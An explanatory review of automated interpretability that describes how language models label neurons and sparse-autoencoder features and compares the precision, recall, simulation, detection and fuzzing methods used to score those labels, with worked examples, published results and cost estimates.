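# The measured accuracy of labels that language models write for neurons and features

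## How a language model labels a feature and what makes a label accurate

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to explain the internal workings of other language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or word fragments), turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can read all the numbers computed along the way, but they don't know in advance what any one number stands for. So they collect text on which one internal quantity is large, give that text to a second language model, and ask for a short description, such as "misspelled words". They then use a language model to test how well the description predicts the quantity on other text.

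The general word for such a quantity is *unit*. The description is its *label* (papers also use explanation, description or interpretation), the model that writes the label is the *explainer*, and the model that tests it is the *scorer*. Researchers use labels in safety audits and to explain how a model produced a particular output, so a wrong label can lead to errors in much of that work.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

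The simplest unit is a neuron, a number that a layer computes by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function. The neuron's value on a given token is its activation. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing, so a short label is unlikely to describe them fully. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

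The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so training gives each thing its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. This works because most of them are absent from any given text. Bricken and colleagues also show that a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. For example, a single on-off neuron might have to help predict four equally likely outcomes. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if it fires for only one outcome and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that fires for two.

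If the meaningful quantities are combinations of neurons, it makes sense to look for the combinations directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe it as the most widely adopted tool for the job. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model on one token. The SAE computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

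where W, D, b and c are numbers that it learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training pushes x̂ to match x while penalising the SAE for having many non-zero entries in f. The list f is much longer than x, but typically fewer than 1% of its entries are non-zero on any one input. Each entry of f is a *feature*, and the matching column of D is the feature's direction, the pattern of activity that it adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE: it learns to predict the output of one of the model's processing blocks from the block's input. Its entries are also features, and researchers label them in the same way.

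Researchers automate labeling because there are too many features to label by hand. Kim and colleagues note that studies relying on manual inspection typically cover about a hundred features. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced automated labeling, with GPT-4 writing a label for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Dictionaries of features soon grew far larger. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2024), Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with up to a million features in a single SAE.

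Machine labels are also cheap. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that running its pipeline on 1.5 million GPT-2 features costs $1,300 in calls to Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

### From text to label to score

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical pipeline, which they ran on SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

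1. They run about 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature is active and how strongly. Some features drop out here. In the Gemma SAEs with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features per layer were never active on this text, which leaves an explainer with nothing to describe.
2. For each remaining feature they select 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, on which the feature is active.
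3. They show the excerpts to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, with double angle brackets around the active tokens and a list of activation strengths after each excerpt. The prompt asks for a concise description of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. The explainer returns a label. For one feature the excerpts included "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return".
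5. They give the label to a scorer together with fresh excerpts, typically 100 on which the feature is active and 100 on which it is not. The scorer has no access to the activations and has to work from the label. With the label above, it ought to accept "We needed to go back to" and reject a passage about a baritone.

The scorer's exact task varies between methods: it may judge whole excerpts, judge marked tokens or predict a number for each token.

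The choice of excerpts in step 2 has a large effect on the label. Many pipelines show the explainer only the excerpts on which the feature is strongest. For one feature, this produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When Paulo and colleagues drew excerpts from the whole range of activation instead, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A scorer sorted 74% of test excerpts correctly with the narrower label and 93% with the wider one. But sampling from the whole range can also make a label worse. For another feature, the top excerpts gave a clear label about food and leftovers, and the scorer was right 89% of the time. Excerpts from the whole range gave a vague label about prepositions, articles and words of possession, and accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

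Most labelling still works from excerpts like these. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe the direction in words.

### Precision and recall

An SAE finds its features without human guidance, so there are no known correct labels to compare a new label against. Researchers can instead check whether the label predicts the unit's behaviour. EleutherAI therefore treats the label as a classifier that predicts the unit will be active on text that fits the label. Each excerpt then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it fits the label and whether the unit is active on it.

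- True positives (TP): the text fits the label and the unit is active.
- False positives (FP): the text fits the label but the unit is inactive.
- False negatives (FN): the text does not fit the label but the unit is active.
- True negatives (TN): the text does not fit and the unit is inactive.

Precision is how much of the text that fits the label activates the unit. Recall is how much of the text that activates the unit fits the label.

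precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A label that is too broad produces false positives, which lower its precision. Recall falls when a label is too narrow and produces false negatives, as when it names only one meaning of a polysemantic unit.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test set holds 10,000 excerpts (the counts here are invented) and "stop" occurs in 200 of them. It follows "don't" in 25, "won't" in 15 and neither in the other 160, so the feature is active on exactly 40 excerpts.

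| Label | Excerpts that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 40 | 40 | 40/40 = 1.00 | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| "stop" (too broad) | 200 | 40 | 40/200 = 0.20 | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 25 | 25 | 25/25 = 1.00 | 25/40 = 0.63 |

Identifying the correct label requires measuring both precision and recall. The broad label has the same recall as the correct one, even though it is wrong four times out of five, and the narrow label has the same precision as the correct one.

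Three other measures are also common. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active excerpts that the scorer classifies correctly and the share of inactive excerpts that it classifies correctly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is used when the scorer rates how well each excerpt fits the label. It equals the chance that a random active excerpt gets a higher rating than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. Correlation, usually Pearson's, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predicted activations rise and fall in proportion to the real ones.

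These measures can rank the same labels differently. In the "stop" example, the broad label has a balanced accuracy of 0.99 and the narrow one 0.81, because the broad label's 160 false positives are only 1.6% of the 9,960 inactive excerpts. Correlation favors the narrow label, at 0.79 to 0.44. The example's numbers are invented, but real SAE features are also active on very little text, so this situation is normal for them.

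The names of the measures also vary between papers. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the choice of what counts as the prediction is arbitrary. Some published work treats the unit as a detector of the concept, instead of treating the label as a predictor of the unit, which swaps precision and recall. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for what is called recall here, and "sensitivity" for what is called precision.

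Measuring a label's accuracy also requires deciding what counts as active. An SAE feature is zero on most text, so any value above zero can count. For a neuron, researchers have to choose a cut-off, for instance the top 5% of its activations. The threshold matters a good deal even for SAE features. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in their one-layer model, using the characters themselves instead of a language model to decide which tokens fit the label. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so the label's recall was 81%. Recall was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% at activations above 5. The label's precision was also imperfect, because the feature was inactive on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active instead.

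### What activates a unit, what it encodes and what it causes

Precision and recall test whether a label describes the text that activates a unit, but people often take the label to describe what the unit encodes as well. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The neuron might encode that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. Which of these it does cannot be determined from the excerpts that activate it, because the neuron would be active on the same periods in either case.

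A claim about what a unit *causes* implies that changing its activation will change the model's output in a particular way, such as making a capital letter more likely. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) presents separate tests for activation and causation. The first checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the text that refers to a concept, and the second intervenes on the neuron to check whether the concept affects the model's output through that neuron.

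An activation can contain information that the model does not use. Because an SAE learns from activations alone, it could in principle pick up regularities in the text that play no part in the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by setting the Arabic feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about systems that turn an activation into text and then rebuild the activation from that text. A successful rebuild shows that the text holds enough information to recover the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

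Some features have a simple effect on the model's output but no simple pattern in the text that activates them. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on an assortment of function words and punctuation marks. Llama 3 70B, the explainer, found no further pattern in the excerpts. When the researchers also gave it a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which included "she", "her" and "herself", it revised its label to mention female pronouns. Researchers call this an *output feature*. A scorer that uses only the activating text would give the revised label a lower score, although that label better describes what the feature does.

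A label that looks obviously right can also describe a feature's effect on the model well but describe poorly what activates the feature. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) presented a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic turned the feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge, as the label would predict. But according to a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active, and the name came from the examples with the highest activation. If that is right, the label has low recall.

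## Simulation scoring

When OpenAI introduced automated labelling in May 2023, Steven Bills and nine colleagues also scored each label that GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from its label and measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Later scoring methods developed from this one.

### The procedure and the formula

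*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model. For each neuron, OpenAI picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations and wrote a label.

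A second call to GPT-4 then acted as the scorer, which OpenAI calls the simulator. It received the label and ten new excerpts without activations, and predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. For each token it had only the text up to that point, which is also all that GPT-2 has when it computes the activation. The neuron is especially active on five of the excerpts, and the other five were chosen at random, a mixture known as top-and-random sampling.

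The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Write aᵢ for the real activation on token i, sᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and s̄ for their averages. Then

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

The sums run over all 640 tokens in the ten excerpts, so the formula gives one pooled correlation rather than an average of ten. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) applied this formula to GPT-4's stored predictions for 400 of the neurons and reproduced the published score for each.

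A case with six tokens shows how the score behaves. Suppose the real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 2.33 and 1.67. The sum in the numerator comes to 56.7, and the two sums of squares to 67.3 and 83.3, so the score is 56.7 / √(67.3 × 83.3), or about 0.76. The label led the scorer to only one of the two active tokens, yet the score is close to the 0.8 that OpenAI treats as a good result. Other predictions for the same six tokens give these scores:

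| Predictions | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | Found the stronger active token, missed the weaker | 0.76 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | The same, but with a much lower number | 0.76 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 | Found the weaker active token, missed the stronger | 0.49 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Found both | 0.99 |
| 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Found both, plus one inactive token | 0.70 |

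The first two rows match because correlation ignores scale, so the scorer has to get the pattern right but not the overall level. The third row is lower because strong activations contribute more to the sums than weak ones, so a label that covers only a neuron's strongest activations can still score well. The last row shows that one false alarm lowered the score more than one miss in this example, so the formula itself penalizes labels that are too broad.

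### What the scores were

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons (48 layers of 6,400), and OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its labels for them scored poorly. The average score in Chen's sample of 400 neurons was 0.16. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write new labels for randomly chosen neurons and used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as the scorer. Their average was slightly lower, at about 0.12.

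A small group of neurons scored much higher. OpenAI announced more than 1,000 at 0.8 or above, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. According to Lee and colleagues, the best thousand scored between 0.83 and 0.98, and most were in the first few layers. OpenAI thought later layers might be harder to explain, and that this might be why the technique works less well on larger models. It also described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean only that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activates it most.

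The cause of a low score is hard to identify. The neuron may be polysemantic, or may respond to something that people have no word for. GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern. Or the label may be fine and the scorer may have applied it badly. Some evidence supports this last explanation. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of OpenAI's paper, notes that larger models make better scorers but that none had reached human performance. Lee and colleagues took neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data and used GPT-4 to write new labels for them. These labels averaged 0.23 with the weaker scorer. Yet when five of the researchers looked at such neurons' activations and rated GPT-4's labels from 1 to 5, the average was about 4.4. This evidence is weak, since the raters had co-written the paper and the neurons were among the easier ones, but it suggests that a label can look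 right to people and still score badly.

OpenAI tried several ways to raise the scores:

- **Larger explainers.** Average scores rose with the explainer's capability, though Bau Lab describes the improvement as slow. In Lee and colleagues' test on random neurons, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.096 and GPT-4 0.121 with OpenAI's original prompt. GPT-3.5 then reached 0.125 with a simpler prompt that gave the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. For these neurons, then, changing the prompt helped as much as changing the model. The simpler prompt made no real difference to GPT-4.
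- **Revision.** GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label, and then revised the label in light of the neuron's actual activations on them. This also raised scores.
- **Human labels.** OpenAI found that people wrote better labels than GPT-4. The gap seems to have been small. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, read the same results as showing that GPT-4 came very close to the average human label when both worked from similar data.

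If human labels did only a little better, poor explainers can't be the main reason for the low scores. Another OpenAI experiment suggests that the neurons themselves contribute. The researchers held the scorer's predictions fixed and looked for a weighted combination of neurons whose activation correlated better with those predictions. In layer 10, these combinations averaged 0.718, according to Bau Lab, while single neurons averaged 0.147. Some increase was inevitable because the procedure maximises the score directly, but an increase this large is consistent with superposition.

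### Why labels that are too broad still score well

A label can get a high score even when it is too broad, as OpenAI's labels often were. Leo Gao of OpenAI found a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" gets a high score for this neuron, although the neuron is inactive on most of those uses. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites this case as evidence that the score depends disproportionately on recall.

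*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* explains how this happens. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, half of the text that fits the label leaves the neuron inactive, so the label's precision is 0.5. Now consider the ten excerpts used for scoring. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the label predicts those correctly. The error can come to light only if "2001" turns up among the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is

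1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p at 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases the label can get a perfect score.

The real chance is probably somewhat higher, because neighbouring years often occur together, and a top excerpt about "the 2000 and 2001 seasons" would also expose the error. Even then, the error would lower the score only slightly. If the ten excerpts contain "2000" five times and "2001" once, the neuron's activation is the same on every "2000", and the scorer predicts a 10 for all six, the correlation over the 640 tokens is still 0.91. That would put this label among the best in OpenAI's data.

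The cause is the choice of excerpts, and not the use of correlation. In the earlier "stop" example, correlation over all 10,000 excerpts favours the narrow label ("stop" after "don't") over the broad one ("stop"). Now score both labels on five active excerpts and five random ones:

- The broad label's error shows up only if the five random excerpts include one of the 160 in which "stop" follows some other word. The chance of that is about 8%.
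- The narrow label's error shows up if at least one of the five active excerpts contains "won't stop", as 15 of the 40 do. If the feature is equally strong after both words, the chance is about 92%.

So the sampling reverses the ranking. Top excerpts mainly test whether a label covers what activates the unit, at least where the unit is most active. The procedure does not oversample text that fits the label but leaves the unit inactive. The effect shows in OpenAI's data, where labels that scored 0.8 or more had a precision of only 0.64 on text written to test them.

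*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because their features become rarer and more specific. The paper did not use GPT-4 to measure precision, because having it predict every token would have taken an extremely large amount of compute. It instead used labels made of short token patterns with wildcards, which take much less compute because a program can check them against text without a language model. However, these patterns can express only very simple regularities.

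### Sampling from the top, and the move to SAE features

Scoring labels on random text alone would remedy this. Cunningham and colleagues, who extended simulation from neurons to SAE features, agree that it is the better test if the sample is large enough. They defend top-and-random sampling by arguing that the sample is never large enough, because most features are active so rarely that 640 random tokens will usually contain no strong activation.

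*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of all tokens. Ten random excerpts of 64 tokens would contain an active token at most 6% of the time. Otherwise, every real activation is zero, so the denominator of the correlation is also zero and the label has no score. A researcher would need about 50,000 tokens of random text to expect five active tokens, and the scorer would have to make predictions for all 50,000.

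This is a good reason to include top excerpts, but it doesn't justify leaving out text that fits the label and might not activate the unit. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate such text as part of revising labels, but the standard score does not use it.

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They changed little in OpenAI's procedure:

1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the feature's activations, and rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
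2. They found the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and gave five of them to GPT-4, which wrote the label. They skipped any feature that had fewer than 20 fragments with some variation in its activation.
3. GPT-3.5 predicted activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones. It replaced GPT-4 as the scorer because the method needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's public interface did not provide these for GPT-4.
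4. The correlation over all ten fragments was the feature's score.

The scores for the first five features in one early layer illustrate the range. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and one about the number 5 scored 0.57. A label about parts of names scored 0.33, and one about legal terms scored 0.19. The vaguest of the five, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, meaning the predictions tended to be slightly higher where the feature was less active.

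The researchers used these scores to compare SAE features with other units, 150 of each kind: single dimensions of the model's activations, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. SAE features scored highest on average in the early layers, but their advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last layer. When the researchers repeated the scoring on random fragments only, all the scores fell considerably, as OpenAI's had, but SAE features still scored higher than the other units, especially in the early layers.

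Top-and-random sampling also allows predictions to score well if they are based on which excerpts come from the top. On OpenAI's own data, Chen found that a rule that ignores the label outscored GPT-4's predictions. Researchers still use simulation, however. *NeuronScope* (2026), which studies polysemantic neurons, defines its score as the same correlation on held-out text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies simulation to SAE features, with Gemini Flash as the scorer. Gemini Flash is prompted to return a plain list of numbers between 0 and 10, so the method can also be used with models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities.

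The main practical obstacle has been cost. In July 2024 EleutherAI found that simulating a feature on just five excerpts took about 24,000 tokens of prompt and 1,600 tokens of output, because the scorer has to write a number for every token of text. For a million features, this came to $4,700 with GPT-4o mini and $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly 30 times the $160 and $3,400 it cost to write the labels with the same models.

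## Detection and fuzzing tests

Simulation requires a predicted activation for every token, and for an SAE feature nearly all the correct values are zero. Paulo and colleagues argue that it is more useful to predict whether the feature is active at all. The variation in a feature that is usually zero comes mainly from whether it is active, and much less from how strongly. A predictor could therefore capture most of the variation by giving the feature's average active value wherever the label fits and zero elsewhere.

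A short calculation shows how much it could capture. Suppose a feature is rarely active, and its values when active have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A perfect yes/no predictor then explains about

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

of the feature's variance. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 (invented numbers), that is 25/29, or 86%. Differences in strength account for the other 14%.

If so, a label should mostly help tell active text from inactive text. Simulation tests this poorly because it concentrates on strongly active excerpts, while Paulo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of the relevant excerpts activate any given SAE feature. They therefore judge each label as a yes/no classifier. EleutherAI released their methods as an open-source library, delphi. According to its documentation, the default run labels features with Llama 3.1 70B, scores the labels by detection, and reports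 the number of false positives and false negatives and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

A yes/no test doesn't measure whether the label explains why a feature is stronger on some text than on other text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this. Its scorer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, predicts which band of activation strength each of 50 documents came from, with inactive documents as the lowest band. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual bands.

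### What the scorer sees and answers

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five shuffled, unmarked excerpts at a time. It answers 1 for each excerpt it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the others. The score is the share of correct answers across the whole test set. Paulo and colleagues use equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, so guessing scores 0.5.

Fuzzing has the same format, but some tokens in each excerpt have double angle brackets around them. The scorer answers 1 only if every marked token fits the label. Both prompts include worked examples, among them these for the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position":

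| Excerpt mentions | Detection answer | Tokens marked for fuzzing | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tight end | 1 | "tight end" | 1 |
| A defensive end | 0 | "defensive", "to the" | 0 |
| Tackles and a guard | 1 | "line", "tackle" (twice), "guard" | 1 |

The second fuzzing answer is 0 because "to the" has nothing to do with football. The detection answers are harder to reconcile, because the scorer should accept tackles and a guard but reject a defensive end, although none of them is a tight end. So even the worked examples don't make clear how broadly the scorer should read a label.

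Where researchers place the wrong marks affects what fuzzing measures. In EleutherAI's first version, from July 2024, all 70 excerpts activated the feature. Fifty had marks on the active tokens, and 20 had marks on randomly chosen inactive ones. The scorer therefore couldn't use an excerpt's subject to tell whether the marks were right, and had to judge individual tokens. Llama 3 70B did very badly on the wrongly marked excerpts, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. According to Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, its version puts the random marks on excerpts that do not activate the feature. This is easier because the scorer can often reject such an excerpt on its subject alone.

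A label can score well on fuzzing without specifying which parts of a text activate the feature. One of Paulo and colleagues' features in Gemma 2 9B had a label about URLs containing query parameters, which scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The marks in the fuzzing examples were either on links or on text that was mostly not links, so the scorer could do well by recognizing links. For simulation, it had to predict which parts of a URL activate the feature, which the label doesn't specify. Chen also found that the marks can reveal the answer, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* rates fuzzing as unreliable and detection as the most stable of four scores.

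### Labels that are right about tokens but wrong about contexts

The same label can score very differently on detection and fuzzing. Another Gemma 2 9B feature is active on "is needed" in a sentence about the software Magento, and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". Llama 3.1 70B's label for it was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a note that the tone is often formal or descriptive. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing.

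The difference comes from the marks. When the scorer is given an excerpt with "is" in brackets, it can check that "is" is a linking verb, and the label passes. When it is given the whole excerpt without marks, the label helps little, because almost any paragraph contains a linking verb. The scorer rejected the two sentences above and accepted others that do not activate the feature, including one about a neuroscientist's praise for some research. A label that describes the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature tends to score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

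A label can also describe the right context but the wrong tokens, and it should then score well in detection and poorly in fuzzing. For example, if a feature is active on commas in recipes and its label is "names of ingredients", the scorer will pick out the recipes in detection but reject the marked commas in fuzzing. This is why Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

They also tried two cheaper scores that do not ask the scorer for a judgement. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and each excerpt into lists of numbers, and measures by AUROC whether active excerpts are closer to the label than inactive ones. Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts an excerpt when it has the label than when it has the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences", and checks, also by AUROC, whether the gain is larger on active excerpts. (A further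 method, intervention scoring, tests labels for a feature's effect on the model's output.)

Embedding scores can fail on labels that the other methods handle well. One label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. The same label scored 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence that contains "plus" is not particularly close in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

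### Cost and agreement with human ratings

Detection and fuzzing are cheap because the scorer writes one digit per excerpt. For 100 excerpts, that comes to about 240 output tokens, against 46,700 for simulation when the scorer writes out a number for every token. A faster form of simulation gets all the predictions in one pass, but it needs token probabilities that the providers of the best closed models withhold. Paulo and colleagues estimate these costs for scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

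| Method | Llama 3.1 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one pass | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring costs about $50. With the same scorer, fuzzing is 5 to 35 times cheaper than simulation, depending on the form of simulation. The practical gap may be larger, because a researcher could use Llama, the cheaper model, for fuzzing but might want Claude for simulation. The two models gave similar detection and fuzzing scores to the same labels, but Claude was better at simulation, with a median of 0.33 to Llama's 0.29.

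To find out whether the cheap scores agree with people, Paulo and colleagues had human raters compare 81 labels with 700 excerpts, at least five per label. The raters used a four-point scale that ran from a label unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the average human rating and each score was:

- 0.69 for fuzzing
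- 0.60 for simulation
- 0.59 for detection
- 0.34 for surprisal
- 0.32 for embedding

With 81 labels, each of the top three figures has a standard error of about 0.07 or 0.08, so fuzzing's lead is only suggestive and the gap between simulation and detection is not meaningful. The scale measures how well a label fits a given excerpt, and a label that is much too broad can fit every excerpt on which its feature is active. High agreement with these ratings is therefore weak evidence that a score detects overly broad labels.

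*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compares detection and fuzzing scores with intruder detection, a human test that uses no labels. People see several excerpts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and try to pick the one that doesn't. Across 56 features, their accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Features whose excerpts look alike to people also tend to get labels that score well, particularly on fuzzing.

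The scores also agree only partly with each other. Across 800 labels for Gemma 2 9B features, the Spearman correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. The high figure for fuzzing makes sense, because predicting a sparse feature token by token mostly means finding the active tokens, while detection depends more on recognising the right kind of text.

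### Which excerpts the explainer sees

Paulo and colleagues used these scores to find out what makes a good label. They tested labels for more than 500 features, mostly from an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Gemma 2 9B. Each label was tested on 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts, with ten of the active excerpts drawn from each decile of the feature's activation. This test is broader than top-and-random simulation because half of the active excerpts are below the feature's median activation.

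With Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on both. Labels from a larger explainer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did about as well, with medians of 0.75 on both tests, and labels that a person wrote for 100 of the features had medians of 0.75 and 0.74. Labels from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had medians of 0.70 on both. Scores depended more on the type of unit being labeled. In Llama 3.1 8B, labels for SAE features scored 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection, while labels for neurons scored only 0.55 and 0.53, even when the researchers counted a neuron as active only on tokens where it was among the 32 strongest.

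The choice of excerpts for the explainer had a modest effect on the medians:

| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most strongly active | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| A random sample of all active excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The choice of excerpts involves a trade-off that these medians don't show. Labels from the top excerpts are short and specific, and they are better at rejecting inactive text, but they miss more of the active text, especially when the activation is weak. Labels from the whole range also lose accuracy on weak activations, though less steeply, and their main risk is vagueness. The "buffer" feature described earlier had a label that was too narrow when written from the top excerpts, and the food feature had one that was too vague when written from the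 whole range. Fuzzing gives the same result as detection for both features. Sampling from the whole range raised the "buffer" feature's fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and lowered the food feature's from 0.89 to 0.57.

A test that uses only strongly active excerpts would miss this loss of accuracy, so a pipeline that both writes and scores labels using the top excerpts will make the labels look more complete than they are.

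It is less clear that a label should have to cover the weakest activations. EleutherAI suggests that they are often less related to the "true" feature, in which case a label that leaves them out may fairly describe what the SAE has learned. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature fits this view, since only a quarter of the tokens on which it was barely active were in Arabic script. But weak activations are still part of what the SAE computes, and anyone who uses such a label to predict when the feature is active will get them wrong.

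### Inactive excerpts that resemble active ones

Detection includes inactive excerpts, so in principle it can catch labels that are too broad. But Paulo and colleagues draw these excerpts at random, which lets overly broad labels pass, as in simulation. They point out that such a test can't show whether a feature is active on a word in general or only in a certain context.

In the invented "stop" example, the broad label wrongly fits 160 of the 9,960 inactive excerpts, so a test with 100 randomly drawn inactive excerpts would include 1.6 of these errors on average. If the scorer applies the label perfectly, it accepts all 100 active excerpts and one or two inactive ones. The label's precision is then about 98% on the test, compared with 20% on the full set of text.

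A harder test uses inactive excerpts that resemble active ones, often called hard negatives. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both kinds of test on the same labels. Their paper is mainly about unusually large activations that distort other ways of evaluating SAEs, but an appendix reports detection results for SAEs trained on eight models. For each SAE they drew 100 active features at random. One language model wrote the labels and another rated how likely each excerpt was to activate the feature, with up to 50 active excerpts per feature. The inactive excerpts were either random or ones that activated a different feature with a similar direction. The AUROC figures below come from their standard SAEs, and 0.5 is chance:

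| Model studied | Qwen2.5 32B explains: random | Qwen2.5 32B explains: similar feature | Mistral Small 24B explains: random | Mistral Small 24B explains: similar feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
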